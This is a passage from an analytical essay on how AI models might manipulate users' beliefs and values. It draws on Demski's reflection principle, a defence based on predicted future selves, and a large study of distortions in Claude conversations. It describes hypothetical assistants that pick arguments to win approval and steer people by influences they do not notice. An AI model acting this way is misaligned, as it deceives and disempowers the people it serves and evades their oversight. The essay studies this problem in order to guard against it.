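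A defender can reply that this is how it should be, because good teachers lead thoughtful students to different conclusions. A test that allowed only one conclusion would be a theory of what people ought to value, not a test for manipulation. This reply is persuasive if nobody chose the tutor for his conclusion. But an assistant that earned approval for fish dinners would have an incentive to teach like the tutor who thinks that animal pain doesn't matter.

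The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that people can manipulate others without undermining their rationality, even by giving them good reasons. A politician may give voters sound arguments only because they work, and would have used bad ones just as readily. On this view, we also have to look at how the influencer chose the arguments. The assistant's developer can check this more easily than the woman can. If the assistant's lessons change when the developer stops rewarding it for fish dinners, even though the available evidence and arguments are the same, then it was choosing arguments for their effect on her approval. The developer can run this check without knowing what changed in the woman.

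### Changes that a person would endorse

Abram Demski would rely on people's own standards for changing their minds. When a person's values turn out to refer to something that is missing from a better picture of the world, he thinks an AI should learn how people deal with such discoveries, rather than impose a general formula for translating the values. It should especially learn how people think they ought to deal with them, which may differ from what they usually do.

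Judging an influence by how it works helps in the case of the man who stopped believing in his ancestors' ghosts. He distrusted his first reaction and wanted to think carefully, and an assistant could help him do that without first deciding which of his beliefs or values had changed.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Demski makes the idea more precise using a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Let P be a person's present probabilities and X any proposition:

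P(X | my later probability for X will be r) = r

Suppose the woman thinks the probability that fish feel pain is 0.4. If she learned that she would put it at 0.2 after reading the research, she should lower it to 0.2 immediately. But people don't always trust their future opinions. They expect to forget what they had for lunch, and they know that they may get drunk or that someone may deceive them. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if the person would defer to its results in this way, and illegitimate if she wouldn't. He offers this as a convenient definition rather than a deep account, and expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

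The principle implies that her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might end up with. She can expect a month of reading to leave her at either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances, because these average 0.4. If she is certain it will leave her at 0.2, she can't coherently stay at 0.4 now and regard the process as legitimate. She can apply the same test to an assistant that earns approval for fish dinners. If its lessons would bring everyone down to 0.2 regardless of the research results, she has no reason to defer to them.

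Demski extends the idea to wants. Many people could predict that they would enjoy heroin and want more, but they don't want to try it because they don't consider the drug a legitimate way to change what they want. They can judge this without knowing whether heroin would give them a new preference or a new belief about how good it is.

He also suggests how to train a system on this basis. Suppose people have a slow way of revising their opinions that they trust, and a developer has a fast AI system that nobody trusts yet. The developer could train the system to predict where the slow process would end up. The training data would be people's opinions and how they change, so nobody would have to supply the right answers. This training would also favor taking people's corrections into account, since the system would treat legitimate ones as information. But the system might ignore a correction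 that it wrongly classified as illegitimate.

One weakness is that a system can influence what people endorse. Kanwal and Tran limit how far preferences can move, and also require that a person looking back at the end of the period not be too dissatisfied with what has happened. Byrnes notes that a thoroughly brainwashed person would be happy in hindsight about having been brainwashed, so the judgement should ideally come beforehand. But an assistant could first persuade the woman to trust its choice of reading, and then suggest reading that changed what she thought of its later advice. She might approve each step in advance and still reach an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

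Another commenter describes a possible defence, from a report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group. For each action it could take, the system predicts the future version of the person that would result. It takes an action only if these future selves would, on the whole, approve of it. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who saw it would want a world full of paperclips. The future self who saw it would be delighted, but most of the others would not have seen it, and they would reject showing it once an honest AI told them what it had led to.

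The answer then depends on how much each future self counts. Suppose a film shot on a trawler would raise the weight the woman gives to fish pain from 20 to 30, and no film would have the opposite effect. If the futures in which she sees it count for half the total, the average is 25, and if they count for a tenth, it is 21. Nothing the woman believes or wants determines how much each future self should count, and the commenter admits that it is hard to say.

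Reflection may also have no single result. Byrnes asks whether someone with unlimited time to think would go mad, and what fraction of people would arrive even at true beliefs. If the woman's conclusions would depend on which book she read first, "what she would endorse on reflection" doesn't identify one set of values.

A reasonable reply is that it doesn't have to. In another discussion below the essay, one commenter argues that people could tell an obedient AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulative, and to ask about borderline cases. He thinks they would get a future they liked a great deal, though perhaps not the one they would have liked best. His opponent imagines an AI that also has a slight preference for a future full of pink ponies. It would look for ways of getting people to want this that they would not recognise as manipulation at the time, but would if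 they could watch from outside. The first commenter thinks that people who came to want ponies this way would be fine with ponies. The opponent answers that in practice the AI's extra preference would be for people giving positive feedback.

The meal assistant is in that situation. Asking the woman about borderline cases would protect her against influences she can recognise and describe, but much less against a system that improved by finding the influences she didn't notice.

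### Distorted beliefs and distorted values in conversations

If beliefs and preferences were inseparable in practice, researchers who tried to count distortions of each would find it hard to tell them apart. Mrinank Sharma and others attempted such a count in *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, on its consumer website. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a person by making her beliefs about reality less accurate, leading her to value judgements not authentically her own, or getting her to act against her values. An automated classifier rated how serious each of these risks was.

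| Risk | Typical pattern | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | Claude emphatically confirms a speculative theory or a story of persecution | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude declares somebody's behaviour toxic, or tells the user what to prioritise in a relationship | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a complete personal message, which the user seems to send unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

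In a sample of this size, these rates amount to roughly 1,150, 700 and 250 conversations. Milder cases were much more common. The ratings describe what a conversation might do to someone, because the researchers did not measure users' beliefs or values before and after.

Some conversations clearly fall under only one heading, belief or preference. If Claude agrees with a user that a stranger is following her when nobody is, it distorts a belief regardless of what she values. If it tells her to put her career before her family, it can do so without making any factual claim.

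But the categories overlap. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone who asks whether her partner is being manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, her beliefs about the relationship may become less accurate. The summary also lists labelling behaviour "manipulative" as a way Claude can distort value judgements. Like "cruel", the word both describes behaviour and condemns it. The classifier could rate such a conversation high for both risks, but that would not show that the user had changed in two separate ways.

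The category for value judgements also covers judgements that depart from the values a person actually holds. This is narrower than a change in basic preferences, because it assumes that the person still holds those values. Someone who ends a relationship because Claude told her to put her own needs first, and then realises that she never wanted to live that way, may have been mistaken about her own values. If the conversation had changed what she wanted for its own sake, she would have no reason to regret the breakup.

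Users' ratings of the conversations support this reading to some extent. Users rated conversations with a potential for disempowerment more favourably than usual. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgement or against their own values. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. These comparisons rest on the small share of conversations with signs that someone had acted, and those people may have differed from other users in other ways.

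If the pattern holds, the distinction has some practical use, even though the two labels overlap. It would also mean that false beliefs aren't always the easier kind of influence to detect. An outsider can check a belief against the facts, but the person who holds it has no reason to complain. Someone who has acted on values that aren't hers may notice this herself, as long as she still has her own values. A developer who waited for complaints would therefore miss many false beliefs, as well as any complete change of values.
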